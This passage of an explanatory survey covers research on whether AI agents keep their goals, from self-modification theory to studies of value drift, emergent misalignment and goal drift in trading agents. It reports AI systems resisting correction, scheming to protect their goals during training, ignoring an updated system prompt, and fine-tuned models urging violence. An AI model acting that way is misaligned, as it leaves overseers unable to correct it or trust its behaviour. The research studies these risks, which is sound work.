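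The old program could avoid this problem by using a stronger system than its successor. Let T1 be T plus the assumption that everything T proves is true, let T2 be T1 plus the same assumption about T1, and so on. A program that reasons in T1 can approve a successor that reasons in T. But that successor can't approve another one that also uses T, so the rewriting has to stop or continue in a weaker system. A program that starts with T100 can make 100 rewrites before it gets down to T. Each new program can prove less than the one before it, even if it runs faster.

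An agent might be unwise to fully trust an identical successor, even if it could. Yudkowsky described an agent that has to press a button at some point, no matter when. Today it can reason that tomorrow's version will either press the button or have proof that a later version will. Its goal seems safe either way, so it doesn't press the button. Every later version reasons the same way, so no version ever presses it.

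### Changing the rules of trust

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) shows that it isn't enough to let the agent treat a proof that a claim is provable as a proof of the claim. Suppose the dam program proves "either this sluice is safe, or T proves that it is safe". Under the new rule, a proof of either half would allow it to open the sluice, so this proof ought to be enough, but the program still can't act because it has proved neither half. The paper notes that, because of Löb's theorem, no consistent extension of the system can allow the step from "provable" to "true" in general.

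The obstacle also affects agents that don't do formal mathematics. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) derives it from three common assumptions about belief: that an agent believes what follows from its beliefs, that it believes everything its logic can prove, and that when it believes something, it believes that it does. If such an agent can also form sentences about its own beliefs, and takes all its beliefs to be true, it ends up believing everything. According to the paper, most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy use logics with this problem. It proposes two logics that avoid the problem and still describe roughly human knowledge and belief.

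Another possibility is to rely on best guesses instead of proofs. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) describes a *heuristic estimator*, a procedure that makes a best guess from whatever arguments it has and revises the guess when it gets new ones. If it finds an argument that a good argument exists for some claim, it could raise its estimate before seeing the second argument. A proof system that did this would risk contradiction because it can't take back a theorem, but the estimator can lower its estimate again. The paper describes it as plausible that such an estimator could trust itself, but doesn't prove it.

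*Logical induction*, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, proves results about self-trust. Its method assigns probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has settled, such as that the trillion-trillionth digit of pi is a 7. We can think of these probabilities as prices in a market, where a share in a claim pays $1 if the claim is true. The prices must prevent any trader whose strategy can be computed reasonably quickly from making unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

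Suppose a logical inductor's price for a claim will be above 90 cents next month. If its price today, given that information, were only 60 cents, a trader could buy now and sell next month. If such chances kept turning up, the trader's profits would have no limit. So in the long run the inductor's present beliefs have to be consistent with what it is told about its later ones, even though it can't yet work out what those will be. The dam program needed something close to this but couldn't have it.

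But the guarantee applies only in the long run, and the method takes far too much computation to use in practice. Demski and colleagues point out that a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. Its trust in its later self also extends only to beliefs, so an agent could agree with its successor about every fact and still object to how the successor would act on them.

### When would an agent leave itself alone?

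Demski and colleagues studied decisions as well as beliefs. They say an agent trusts a later version of itself if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify that version. They looked for a method of making decisions that an agent using it would have no reason to replace, and many familiar methods fail this test.

Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, he pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid the $10 after heads. After heads, paying only loses the agent money, so many agents would refuse. Before the toss, though, being an agent that pays is worth $45 on average (half of $100 minus half of $10). An agent that would refuse therefore has a reason to rewrite itself, before the toss, into one that pays.

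Under *updateless decision theory*, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, an agent does whatever it would have wanted to commit itself to beforehand. It pays the $10, so it gains nothing by rewriting itself first. The original version had a different weakness. In one example, an agent chooses between a red and a green button, forgets its choice, and then chooses again, knowing that this is the second time. It gets $10 for choosing green twice, $5 for choosing red twice, and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other choice to be red, it does better to choose red each time, so it gets $5 instead of $10. Dai fixed this by having the agent choose all its responses together as a single plan.

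Demski and colleagues proved that the revised version, which settles every future response in one calculation, never strictly prefers to modify itself as long as its success depends only on what it does, not on how it is programmed. They found this unsatisfying because no realistic agent can do that calculation. They then proved a similar result for the original version, which makes one decision at a time and can know how it will make later decisions without knowing what they will be.

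That result depends on several strong assumptions. Each rewrite may change only one response, and the agent must face no coordination traps like the one with the buttons. It must also know how good its later choice will be before knowing what the choice is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. They describe the proofs as sketches. They expect that limits on self-modification will remain in any realistic theory, because an agent that changes itself permanently can't observe all the consequences in a finite time.

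### When small errors grow

Everitt and colleagues proved that an agent keeps its goals if it foresees the effects of its changes, judges them by its present goals and always chooses perfectly. Real agents make mistakes, so Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak asked what happens if an agent chooses only almost perfectly (*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, 2020).

They used the same model, in which the agent gets between 0 and 1 unit of utility at each step and γ makes later steps count for less. But their agent can choose any option whose value is within ε of the best. After t steps in which it could modify itself, the most it may have lost, out of everything it could still have achieved from then on, is roughly

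min(ε / γᵗ⁻¹, 1 / (1 − γ))

The second term is the most the agent can lose. If ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, that maximum is 10, and the possible loss grows as follows.

| Step | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 21 | 0.08 |
| 51 | 1.9 |
| 67 | 10 (everything) |

The loss can grow like this because the agent discounts the future. A loss of 1.9 that comes fifty steps later counts for only about 0.01 today, so an agent that may overlook a loss of 0.01 might accept a rewrite that ruins much of its work fifty steps later. An agent that can't rewrite itself would still have its original goal at that step and would choose almost perfectly by it, but the rewritten agent may no longer have that goal.

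With these numbers, an agent that was ten times more accurate could still lose everything only about 22 steps later than before. Patience helps more than accuracy. If γ is 0.99, an agent with the original accuracy could take more than 900 steps to lose everything.

Tětek and colleagues found that errors of knowledge, by contrast, cause only a limited loss. Suppose the agent always chooses the option it judges best, but its utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 for each outcome. The most it can lose is 2ε/(1 − γ), or about 0.2, whether it has taken one step or a thousand. If its beliefs about the world are off by a similar amount, the limit is about 1.7. That is much worse than a loss of 0.01 at the start, but it doesn't grow, because the agent protects its nearly correct goals and beliefs as carefully as it would protect perfect ones.

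These are the worst possible outcomes, and the researchers don't predict them for every such agent. They assume that the agent can change anything about itself at any time and that nobody corrects it. An agent that made random mistakes would probably do better than one whose mistakes always did the most harm. But the result shows that a long series of rewrites can be unsafe even if each error is small.

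### Losing the ability to learn

An agent could also keep its utility function but get worse at working out what would raise its utility. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, studied agents that rewrite the way they learn. In their model, an agent makes a change only when it has proved that the change will immediately raise its utility, but these changes can still destroy its ability to learn.

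Suppose the dam program has ten past readings from a sensor, each marked safe or dangerous, and has to learn a rule for classifying new readings. The simplest kind of rule marks every reading above some level as dangerous. A rule based on a polynomial of degree 9 can switch between safe and dangerous up to nine times along the scale, so it can fit any ten labels, even random ones. If the program raises the degree whenever that improves its score on the old readings, it will end up with a perfect score on them, but that score will not be evidence that the rule can classify an eleventh reading correctly.

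The *capacity* of a set of rules is the largest number of examples that the set can fit however someone labels them. Here it is one more than the highest degree allowed. Wang and colleagues proved that an agent has a general guarantee of being able to learn from enough examples if and only if the set of all the rules its rewrites could ever lead it to has a fixed limit on its capacity. They use the term "utility–learning tension" for the conflict between raising utility now and staying able to learn.

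An agent that loses the guarantee may still learn. Large neural networks can often fit random labels, yet they do well on new examples of many real tasks. The theorem shows that nobody can promise the agent will succeed on every possible kind of data. That limit matters more for a program that guards a valley than for one that sorts photographs.

Wang and colleagues propose accepting a rewrite only if it improves the agent's results on separate test data by a set margin and keeps the agent within a capacity limit fixed in advance. With high probability, every accepted rewrite then lowers the true error by at least a chosen amount, which limits the number of rewrites. If the error starts at 30%, the lowest possible error is 10%, and every rewrite removes at least 2 percentage points, the agent can make at most ten rewrites.

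But an agent that can rewrite anything can also rewrite the gates. Wang and colleagues suggest making the gates unchangeable, having someone outside the agent enforce them, or requiring every change to them to preserve the same limit. They acknowledge that they haven't solved the problem of how to secure whatever protects the gates.

*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026), by the same three researchers, considers whether people could still correct an agent after it has rewritten itself. Suppose the dam program learns from both its own results and its engineers' corrections, and each rewrite halves the weight it gives to the corrections. After ten rewrites, a correction changes the program about a thousandth as much as before, though it may run the dam as well as ever. This could happen without any hostility, only because the program has found that corrections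 tend to lower its measured utility.

The researchers demonstrated the effect in a small artificial study and don't claim to have confirmed it in systems that people use. If it occurs there, it will be hard to detect, because most tests measure how a system behaves now. They recommend also testing how much a system changes in response to a fixed set of corrections.

### Bounding the drift

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel doubts that a fixed gate would hold. He expects that the changeable parts of an advanced system will find ways around the fixed parts, or that the system will persuade someone else to change those fixed parts. In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024), he proposes giving the system a *metagoal*, a goal about how it manages its other goals.

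One such metagoal uses a theorem about *contractions*. Let F be the rule that turns the system's present goals into its next ones, and let d measure the distance between two sets of goals. F is a contraction if there is a number c below 1 such that, for any goals x and y,

d(F(x), F(y)) ≤ c · d(x, y)

It follows that each change of goals is at most c times as large as the one before. If the first change has size 1 and c is 0.8, the next ones are at most 0.8, 0.64 and 0.512. However many rewrites there are, all the changes together stay below

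1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5

It wouldn't be enough for the changes to keep getting smaller. Changes of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on shrink towards zero, but their total passes 5 at the 83rd change and keeps growing without limit.

The bound doesn't show that the resulting goal is good, or even that it is close to the original. Suppose a single number x describes the system's goals, and each rewrite changes x to F(x) = 0.8x + 1. A system that starts at 0 moves to 1, then 1.8, then 2.44, and approaches 5. One that starts at 10 moves to 9, then 8.2, then 7.56, and also approaches 5. The theorem guarantees the same limit from every starting point. So a contraction can make goals stable by erasing the differences between the goals different designers chose, and the rewriting rule determines which goal remains.

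The result also depends on how we measure the distance between goals. In some of Goertzel's versions, the system can revise this measure too. Changes to its goals might then look smaller only because the measure had changed, though he requires the measure to change gradually. He describes his mathematics as semi-formal, with proofs only in outline. He also offers a looser metagoal that lets goals evolve indefinitely at a moderate pace. This prevents sudden changes, but a thousand changes of 0.01 in the same direction still add up to 10.

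Real systems are noisy, so the changes may never shrink all the way to zero. Mikeda and Goertzel (2026), in *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI*, allow for this by adding a small error term to the condition:

d(F(x), F(y)) ≤ c · d(x, y) + ε

Suppose again that c is 0.8 and the first change is 1, and let ε be 0.1. The goals may then keep moving forever, but they will never be more than (1 + 0.1)/(1 − 0.8) = 5.5 from where they started. The noisy pull-back in the first section had a similar effect on Ruth's standards. In Mikeda and Goertzel's design, the builders have to meet the condition, and no one has yet shown that a working agent meets it.

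### Goals that grow back

A contraction limits the changes a system makes to its goals, but faulty memory, forgetting or tampering can also damage them. In *Goals That Grow Back* (c. 2026), Goertzel asks what would happen if someone deleted the sentence that states an AI system's goal. He thinks most present systems would carry on without it. By contrast, if someone could cut the idea of honesty out of Ruth's mind, she would still notice deceptions, find it hard to lie and remember how lies had hurt her. She would probably form the idea again.

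He says that a system *possesses* a goal if, after damage, it regrows both the goal and the goal's control over what the system does. The goal is then an attractor of the system's own activity. He pictures a dial that shows how far the system is from holding its goal securely. Normal activity must turn the dial down towards zero, and damage may turn it up only in proportion to the damage's severity.

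Goertzel compares two ways to protect a system's goals. A *gate* checks the changes that the system deliberately makes to itself, and a *weave* is the web of memories and connections from which a goal can regrow. A system with only a gate slowly loses its goal, because the gate doesn't check forgetting or damage. If the system has only a weave, one large deliberate change could destroy both the goal and the web it might have regrown from.

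A goal survives rewriting and damage if repair between rewrites undoes enough of the harm. For example, suppose repair halves the total harm to the goal every day, and that total must never go above 4. Each rewrite can then add up to 2 if rewrites happen daily, 3 if they happen every two days, or 3.5 if they happen every three days. More time for repair permits larger changes. If repair removed only 1 a day while daily rewrites added 2, the harm would grow without limit, even though each rewrite looked harmless. An enemy could also destroy the goal without altering it directly, by taking away the memory and computing time that repair needs.

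Goertzel's proposal can be tested more directly than most ideas about goal preservation. An experimenter would copy a system, damage the copy by deleting the statement of its goal, erasing some related memories or cutting the links between the goal and its actions, and measure how long the goal took to recover. The results should predict how the system recovers from kinds of damage the experimenter hasn't tried. Goertzel believes the OmegaClaw agents he works with can have goals in this sense. But he had not run the experiments when he published the proposal, and no results seem to have appeared by early October 2026.

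*Layered Mutability* (2026) describes a small experiment in which researchers changed an AI agent's description of itself and later restored the original. Even after the restoration, the agent's behaviour partly followed the changed version. This suggests that an agent's habits can outlast the text that produced them, so it matters to measure behaviour as well as the stated goal. Lasting habits would help goals survive, including bad ones that people want to remove. The evidence is preliminary, because the experiment used only one family of models and a few hand-made tasks.

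One reader of Goertzel's post objected that his system might treat a correction as damage. The dial measures how far the system has moved from its present goal, but not whether the move was an improvement. Suppose the dam's engineers find that their program protects the valley by flooding a village upstream. They rewrite its goal to include protecting the village, but over the next week the program's memories and habits restore the old goal. A program that is better at recovering from damage will also be harder to correct. To distinguish correction from damage, it would need more information than its distance from the old goal, such as who made the change and why they said they made it.

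## Do trained language models keep the dispositions they were given?

The dam program is imaginary, but companies already train language models to be helpful, tell the truth and refuse to assist with crimes, and want these dispositions to last. Researchers can copy a model, disturb the copy and measure what happens, so they can apply the recovery test much more strictly than psychologists can with people.

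A language model can change in two ways. Training changes its weights, and they stay changed until someone trains it again. While people use the model, its weights usually stay fixed, but the text it reads grows with every message, and everything it writes depends on that text. Its state therefore consists of both the weights and the text. A bookkeeper would be in a similar position if her brain returned to the same condition every night and she knew about earlier work only from a file on her desk. Her conduct could change over a year as the file grew, but a colleague could undo the change by taking the file away.

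### Will the goals drift or set hard?

In 2023 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues warned that an AI system's goals might drift, and that a means might turn into an end, which they called *intrinsification*. For example, someone who saves money to buy a house may end up unable to spend it. An AI agent that has to make money before it can fund a hospital might go on making money after it has enough.

Other researchers have argued that a model's goals could stop changing altogether, an idea the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined in his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*. Suppose a model in training comes to want as many paperclips as possible in the distant future, and understands that training will change it if it scores badly. According to the argument for goal preservation, it has a reason to score as well as it can so that its goal survives. Carlsmith calls the claim that its goals will basically stop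 changing from then on the *crystallization hypothesis*. The reasoning is that training keeps only changes that raise the score, and the model is already aiming for the highest score it can get. A different aim could only lower the score, so training should improve the model's skills without changing its goal.

Carlsmith doubts the crystallization hypothesis. He imagines an altruist who agrees to stack bricks in a desert for a million years in return for billions of dollars to give away. Throughout, a machine adjusts his brain, making him more likely to repeat what he just did if he stacks better than expected, and less likely if he stacks worse. According to the hypothesis, he will keep his altruism as long as he stacks the bricks as well as possible. Carlsmith thinks he might well come to love good brickwork and be disgusted by bad brickwork. The hypothesis is most plausible for a mind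 whose goals are separate from its skills. But the tastes and habits of attention that make someone good at a job can also be part of what he values, as Dewey thought when he called habits demands for activity.

He also reports a difficulty that Katja Grace pointed out to him. A model that wanted staples would have the same reason to score well as one that wanted paperclips, so training would not favour either goal. The model's goal could then "float around" among all those that lead to the same behaviour, like p and q in the toy device. If the model foresaw that it would end up wanting staples, it might see no point in protecting its current goal by scoring well. Scheming also takes effort, so training might favour a model that simply does the task.

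A looser version of the hypothesis allows the model's goals to change somewhat. Suppose a model wants paperclips of any color, training makes it want blue ones, and paint uses a tenth of its budget. It will then make 90 paperclips instead of 100, an outcome the original model would still find well worth protecting. Carlsmith isn't sure how large such changes in goals would be, but suspects they would be large if training rewarded even tiny improvements in the score.

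In some experiments, models have acted as if they were trying to stop training from changing their values, but this doesn't show that their values would stay fixed if they scored well. Most of the evidence concerns simpler questions, such as when a model acquires its values and how easily further training changes them.

### When a model gets its values

After *pre-training*, in which a model learns to predict text, and supervised fine-tuning, companies usually add a third stage called *preference optimisation*. They show the model pairs of answers and make it more likely to give answers like the preferred one in each pair.

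Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, followed four small models from the Llama-3 and Qwen-3 families through these last two stages. They regularly asked each model 550 questions on eleven topics, such as whether a country should stop immigration. GPT-4o, a larger model, classified each answer's stance on the topic as supportive, opposed or neutral.

Fine-tuning changed the answers early. When the researchers trained a Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, its probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration rose by 38 percentage points, coming close to its peak within the first 9% of training. When they trained the same model on Alpaca, a set of artificial instructions and answers, neutral answers hardly increased, but supportive ones rose by 15 points. These shifts matched the training data, where 72% of the relevant examples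 in WildChat were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. Both datasets were meant to teach models to follow instructions, but the models also picked up the attitudes in them.

Preference optimisation with two popular datasets usually changed these attitudes much less, though in one exception a method raised supportive answers about climate change by 27 points. Bhatia and colleagues suspected that the values lasted because the preferred and rejected answers in the data differed mostly in style. So they made 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. When the supportive answers were preferred, training on these pairs with a method called DPO raised a Llama model's probability of supporting immigration by 53 points. When the opposing answers were preferred, the model moved only part of the way in the other direction.

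Another method, PPO, left the same model almost unchanged whichever answers the training favoured. PPO penalises the model for moving away from its starting point, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and the values changed more when the researchers weakened this penalty. The penalty is part of the training method, so it holds the model near its starting point only until that round of training ends. In most rounds, these models kept their values either because nothing pushed against them or because the method held them in place, so the results don't show that the values would survive a determined attempt to change them.

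### Does a model spring back?

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that a model tends to return to the behaviour it learned in pre-training. They call this tendency *elasticity*. Pre-training uses far more data than later training does, and they compare the two datasets to a stiff spring and a weak spring joined end to end. When someone pulls on the pair, both springs feel the same force F, and their extensions x₁ and x₂ satisfy

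F = k₁x₁ = k₂x₂

where k₁ and k₂ are their stiffnesses. A spring that is 1,000 times weaker stretches 1,000 times as far. In their theory, the size of a dataset plays the part of stiffness. If a model's pre-training data were 1,000 times as large as its safety training data, a little further training on something else would therefore damage its fit to the safety data about 1,000 times as much. They proved a result of this kind for a simplified model of training, using an assumption about how the data are distributed.

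In one of two tests of the idea, researchers saved three successive versions of a model during fine-tuning and collected answers from each. They then trained later versions on earlier versions' answers, and earlier versions on later versions' answers. Training later versions on earlier answers gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, across three Llama models and three datasets. Some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The two directions also used different answers as targets, so part of the difference could be because the earlier answers were easier to predict.

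In the other experiment, the researchers trained Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of safe answers, then on between 100 and 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with more safe training started out safer, but they got worse faster and ended up less safe than the others. After the initial drop, their scores levelled off. The same happened when they trained models to write positive film reviews and then negative ones. The initial drop was steeper in larger models and in models with more pre-training.

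More training on safe examples surprisingly left a model less safe in the end, which supports the claim that such training can be shallow. But a stretched spring returns by itself when released, while a model's weights stay where they are when training stops, so the comparison with springs is misleading in that respect. The unsafe examples pushed the models towards unsafe answers. Pre-training may have made that push more effective, but the experiment doesn't show that the models would have gone back without the unsafe examples.

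### Narrow training, broad effects

Most training is meant to change only certain behaviours. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't tell the user. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, which the researchers called *emergent misalignment*. For instance, it recommended violence as a way to make money quickly and argued for wiping out humanity. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers had chosen.

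Giordani's *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It didn't appear when the code was secure, or when the examples presented the insecure code as educational. Since the educational examples also contained insecure code, the code alone can't explain the effect. The models may have learned something about the kind of assistant that would write such code for a user who hadn't asked for it. Similarly, if Ruth began hiding errors in her clients' accounts, her friends would worry about her honesty in other matters too.

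Researchers have since produced emergent misalignment by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and even unpopular tastes in art and music. In the broadest comparison so far, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets and tested them for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery. They left out test questions on the subject of the training, because a model trained to give bad medical advice will obviously give more of it.

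The score for each behaviour is how much worse it got during training, divided by how much worse it could have got. If a model deceived in 20% of its answers before training and 60% after, its score would be (0.6 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2) = 0.5. The table gives the averages over the 13 datasets. The number before B in a model's name is its size in billions of weights.

| Model | Average over all behaviours | Deception |
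|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 |

Models trained on good answers to the same prompts hardly changed, so the harmful answers seem to have caused the changes in the other models. But some models changed far more than others, and size doesn't explain the differences. Qwen3.8-27B may have changed so little because the training method adjusted less of its unusual network than of the other models' networks. Ministral-3-14B lost almost seven percentage points on tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may be failures of skill. Each model was also trained only once on each dataset, so it's unclear how much the results would vary if the training were repeated.

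The changes didn't always make a model's character worse in every respect. As with Ruth's honesty, a model can lose one part of a good character while keeping others. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models that gave bad answers equally often on Betley's eight questions. In 68% of the pairs, the two models differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced a rate of zero bad answers on Betley's questions but raised discrimination by 0.18. A researcher who used only those questions would have concluded that the original effect had not appeared.

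### Can better training restore it?

Earlier studies found that a small amount of training on good answers could remove emergent misalignment. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested how lasting this repair was by training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad advice again. The misalignment dropped sharply after 40 examples of good advice. It also stayed low during the second round of bad advice, so the first cycle appeared to have made the model resistant.

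The researchers then noticed that the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When they repeated the experiment with answers of similar length, bad advice could misalign the repaired model again, and the rapid recovery largely disappeared. Good training may still restore good behaviour, but part of what looked like a return to good character came from the difference in answer length.

The form of the training data also affects how far misalignment spreads. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) put the same content into different formats, for instance by rewriting medical advice as computer code. This reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5%. They could also partly predict the spread before any harmful training. When a network processes a prompt, its units produce numbers called *activations*, which place the prompt at a point in a space with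 thousands of dimensions. To make the prediction, Li and colleagues found the average point of the training prompts in the original model and measured how far 822 other prompts were from it.

After the harmful training, models gave more harmful answers to prompts near that average point than to prompts far from it. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73. The relationship is probably weaker for single prompts, because the researchers averaged the scores in groups of up to 20 before calculating the correlation. Still, the result suggests that the models applied what they had learned to similar prompts, as they do after any other training.

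### Drift in use

When people use a model as an agent, they usually give it a goal in a *system prompt*, a set of instructions at the start of the text. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested how well four models kept to such a goal while managing a simulated investment fund. For example, a model might have to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio while emails and news articles urged it to think about profits. None of these messages told it to change its goal.

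The researchers compared each model's purchases under pressure with those it made without pressure. A model that put 80% of its budget into suitable shares without pressure and 60% under pressure would have a drift score of 0.2. When prompted simply to maximise profits, the models ended with scores between 0.51 and 0.93, compared with 0.25 to 0.37 when prompted to minimise emissions. A stronger prompt, which described the assigned goal as the model's "one and only goal", almost eliminated the drift.

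That remedy was less effective in a test of intrinsification. Models were instructed to pursue profits until the fund reached a certain size, and then switch to their main goal of reducing emissions. They drifted more the longer they had pursued profits. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of trading. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought unsuitable shares in 240 runs, but under the hardest conditions it failed to sell a few it already had. Models were generally better at no longer buying unsuitable shares than at selling the ones they already held.

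Arike and colleagues then tested whether the models drifted because the goal was too far back in the text. They replaced the profit-making phase with filler of the same length, and the models drifted much less. When they instead replaced the model's own messages from that phase with random strings, drift increased with the number of these messages. The models seemed to be copying the pattern of their earlier replies, even when those replies were nonsense. The researchers consider this evidence only suggestive, because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

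If they are right, a model in use can form something like a habit while its weights stay the same. Each purchase adds an example to the text the model reads and makes a similar purchase more likely, as in Pólya's urn.

### Newer agents

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. With an explicit prompt, these models showed almost no drift over 30 rounds, although GPT-4o mini still drifted. This result alone does not show that the problem has gone away.

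The researchers then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 rounds. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash usually continued in the same direction. The versions of Gemini and Claude that reason before acting typically identified the right goal but had trouble returning to it fully. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 recovered consistently. In a harder test, models took over after a long profit-making phase, and only GPT-5.1 consistently brought its drift back to zero within ten rounds. Most of the others put new money into the right shares but kept the wrong ones they had inherited.

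Both GPT models, which recovered, also followed the system prompt every time a user directly contradicted it. For the other models, this test was a poor predictor of whether they would pick up drift. Qwen3-235B did next best on the test but often picked up GPT-4o mini's drift. Similar experiments in a simulated emergency room showed that the effect of an inherited transcript depends heavily on the setting.

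In another experiment, the researchers let each model pursue profits for 15 rounds, then rewrote the system prompt to make reducing emissions its goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profits. The same persistence would have given them an excellent score in the test with emails and news articles. A tendency to continue the pattern in the text therefore looks like loyalty or drift depending on whether the pattern fits the instructions. The version of Claude that reasons before acting was much better at switching, perhaps because reasoning lets a model compare its instructions with what it has been doing.

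### The assistant as a character

Other researchers have looked for a model's character in its activations. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen and colleagues studied evil, flattery and making things up in two small models. To find the direction for evil, they told a model to be evil, then told it to be good, and subtracted its average activations for the good answers from those for the evil ones. If two of the activations averaged (5, 2) for evil answers and (1, 2) for good ones, the difference would be (4, 0), and a later shift in that direction would be a warning sign that the model was becoming more evil.

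When the researchers fine-tuned the models on flawed data, shifts along these directions closely matched changes in the traits. They could reduce an unwanted trait afterwards by subtracting its direction from the activations, but this also made the models less capable. Adding the direction during training and removing it afterwards worked better. With the evil direction already supplied, for example, the weights didn't have to change as much to fit the bad data.

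*The Assistant Axis* (2026) applies the same approach to the helpful Assistant, the default character people meet when they talk to a model. The researchers found a direction that separates this character from the many others a model can play. They call the model's position along it "somewhat fragile". Users can push a model away from the Assistant on purpose, but it can also drift in ordinary conversations, especially if the user is emotionally vulnerable or asks the model to reflect on its own nature. The researchers could steady the model by keeping its activations within a fixed range along this direction, which has no effect unless the activations would otherwise leave that range.

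No single direction seems to account for bad character in every model, though. Li and colleagues studied a version of Olmo-3.1-32B that had become misaligned after training on bad medical advice. When they removed the direction they had found for its misalignment, its rate of bad answers fell from 4.5% to 1.3%. When they instead removed from the same model the direction they had found in a copy trained on insecure code, the rate rose to 15.3%. Restoring a model this way therefore requires knowing what changed it.

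### Is it only role-play?

A sceptic could say that these experiments show nothing about a model's own dispositions. On this view, a model that is prompted to reduce emissions and later buys shares in an oil company has not lost a goal of its own, but has become worse at playing an assigned role.

The sceptic is partly right about the trading experiments. Arike and colleagues studied only goals that came from prompts, and they made no claims about the models' inner states. The goal of reducing emissions depends on the prompt, just as the clerk's honesty depended on the camera over the till. But when GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-235B received the same prompt and the same transcript, one went back to the goal and the other often didn't, so that difference comes from the models. Similarly, Ruth's instructions come from a client, but we give her credit for following them reliably.

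The objection is weaker against the studies of training. Domingues and colleagues gave each model the same questions before and after fine-tuning, so the difference in its answers must come from how training changed its weights. The sceptic could reply that training only changed which character the model plays. Li and colleagues tested a version of this by comparing fine-tuned models with original models told to be evil. The fine-tuned models again gave worse answers to prompts closer to the training data, with an average correlation of −0.75, compared with only −0.08 for the models told to be evil. Li and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning doesn't simply give a model an evil persona.

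This evidence is weaker than it looks from the averages. The correlations for the evil characters ranged from −0.66 to +0.69 across four models, and in Olmo-3.1-32B the prompted character showed the same pattern as the fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning may also teach a model to play a bad character only in response to certain prompts. Domingues and colleagues cite work in which apparent fixes for emergent misalignment produced models that passed the standard tests but still misbehaved when something in the prompt triggered the behavior.

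Even if a model is always playing a character, it can have dispositions, since these are only tendencies to act. If an actor took a job at Ruth's firm and played an honest bookkeeper every day for thirty years, the clients would get their money back. They would still want to know what might make him drop the part. Researchers can begin to find out what might make a model drop its character by varying the prompts, the transcripts and the later training.

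It is harder to tell whether a model endorses its goal. At the end of each trading run that combined a change of goal with outside pressure, Arike and colleagues asked the model what goal it was pursuing. The answers mostly matched the trades. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never gave the wrong goal, while GPT-4o mini did so in a large majority of runs. But these answers are weak evidence of what a model endorses, because the transcript that affected its trades also affected its answers.
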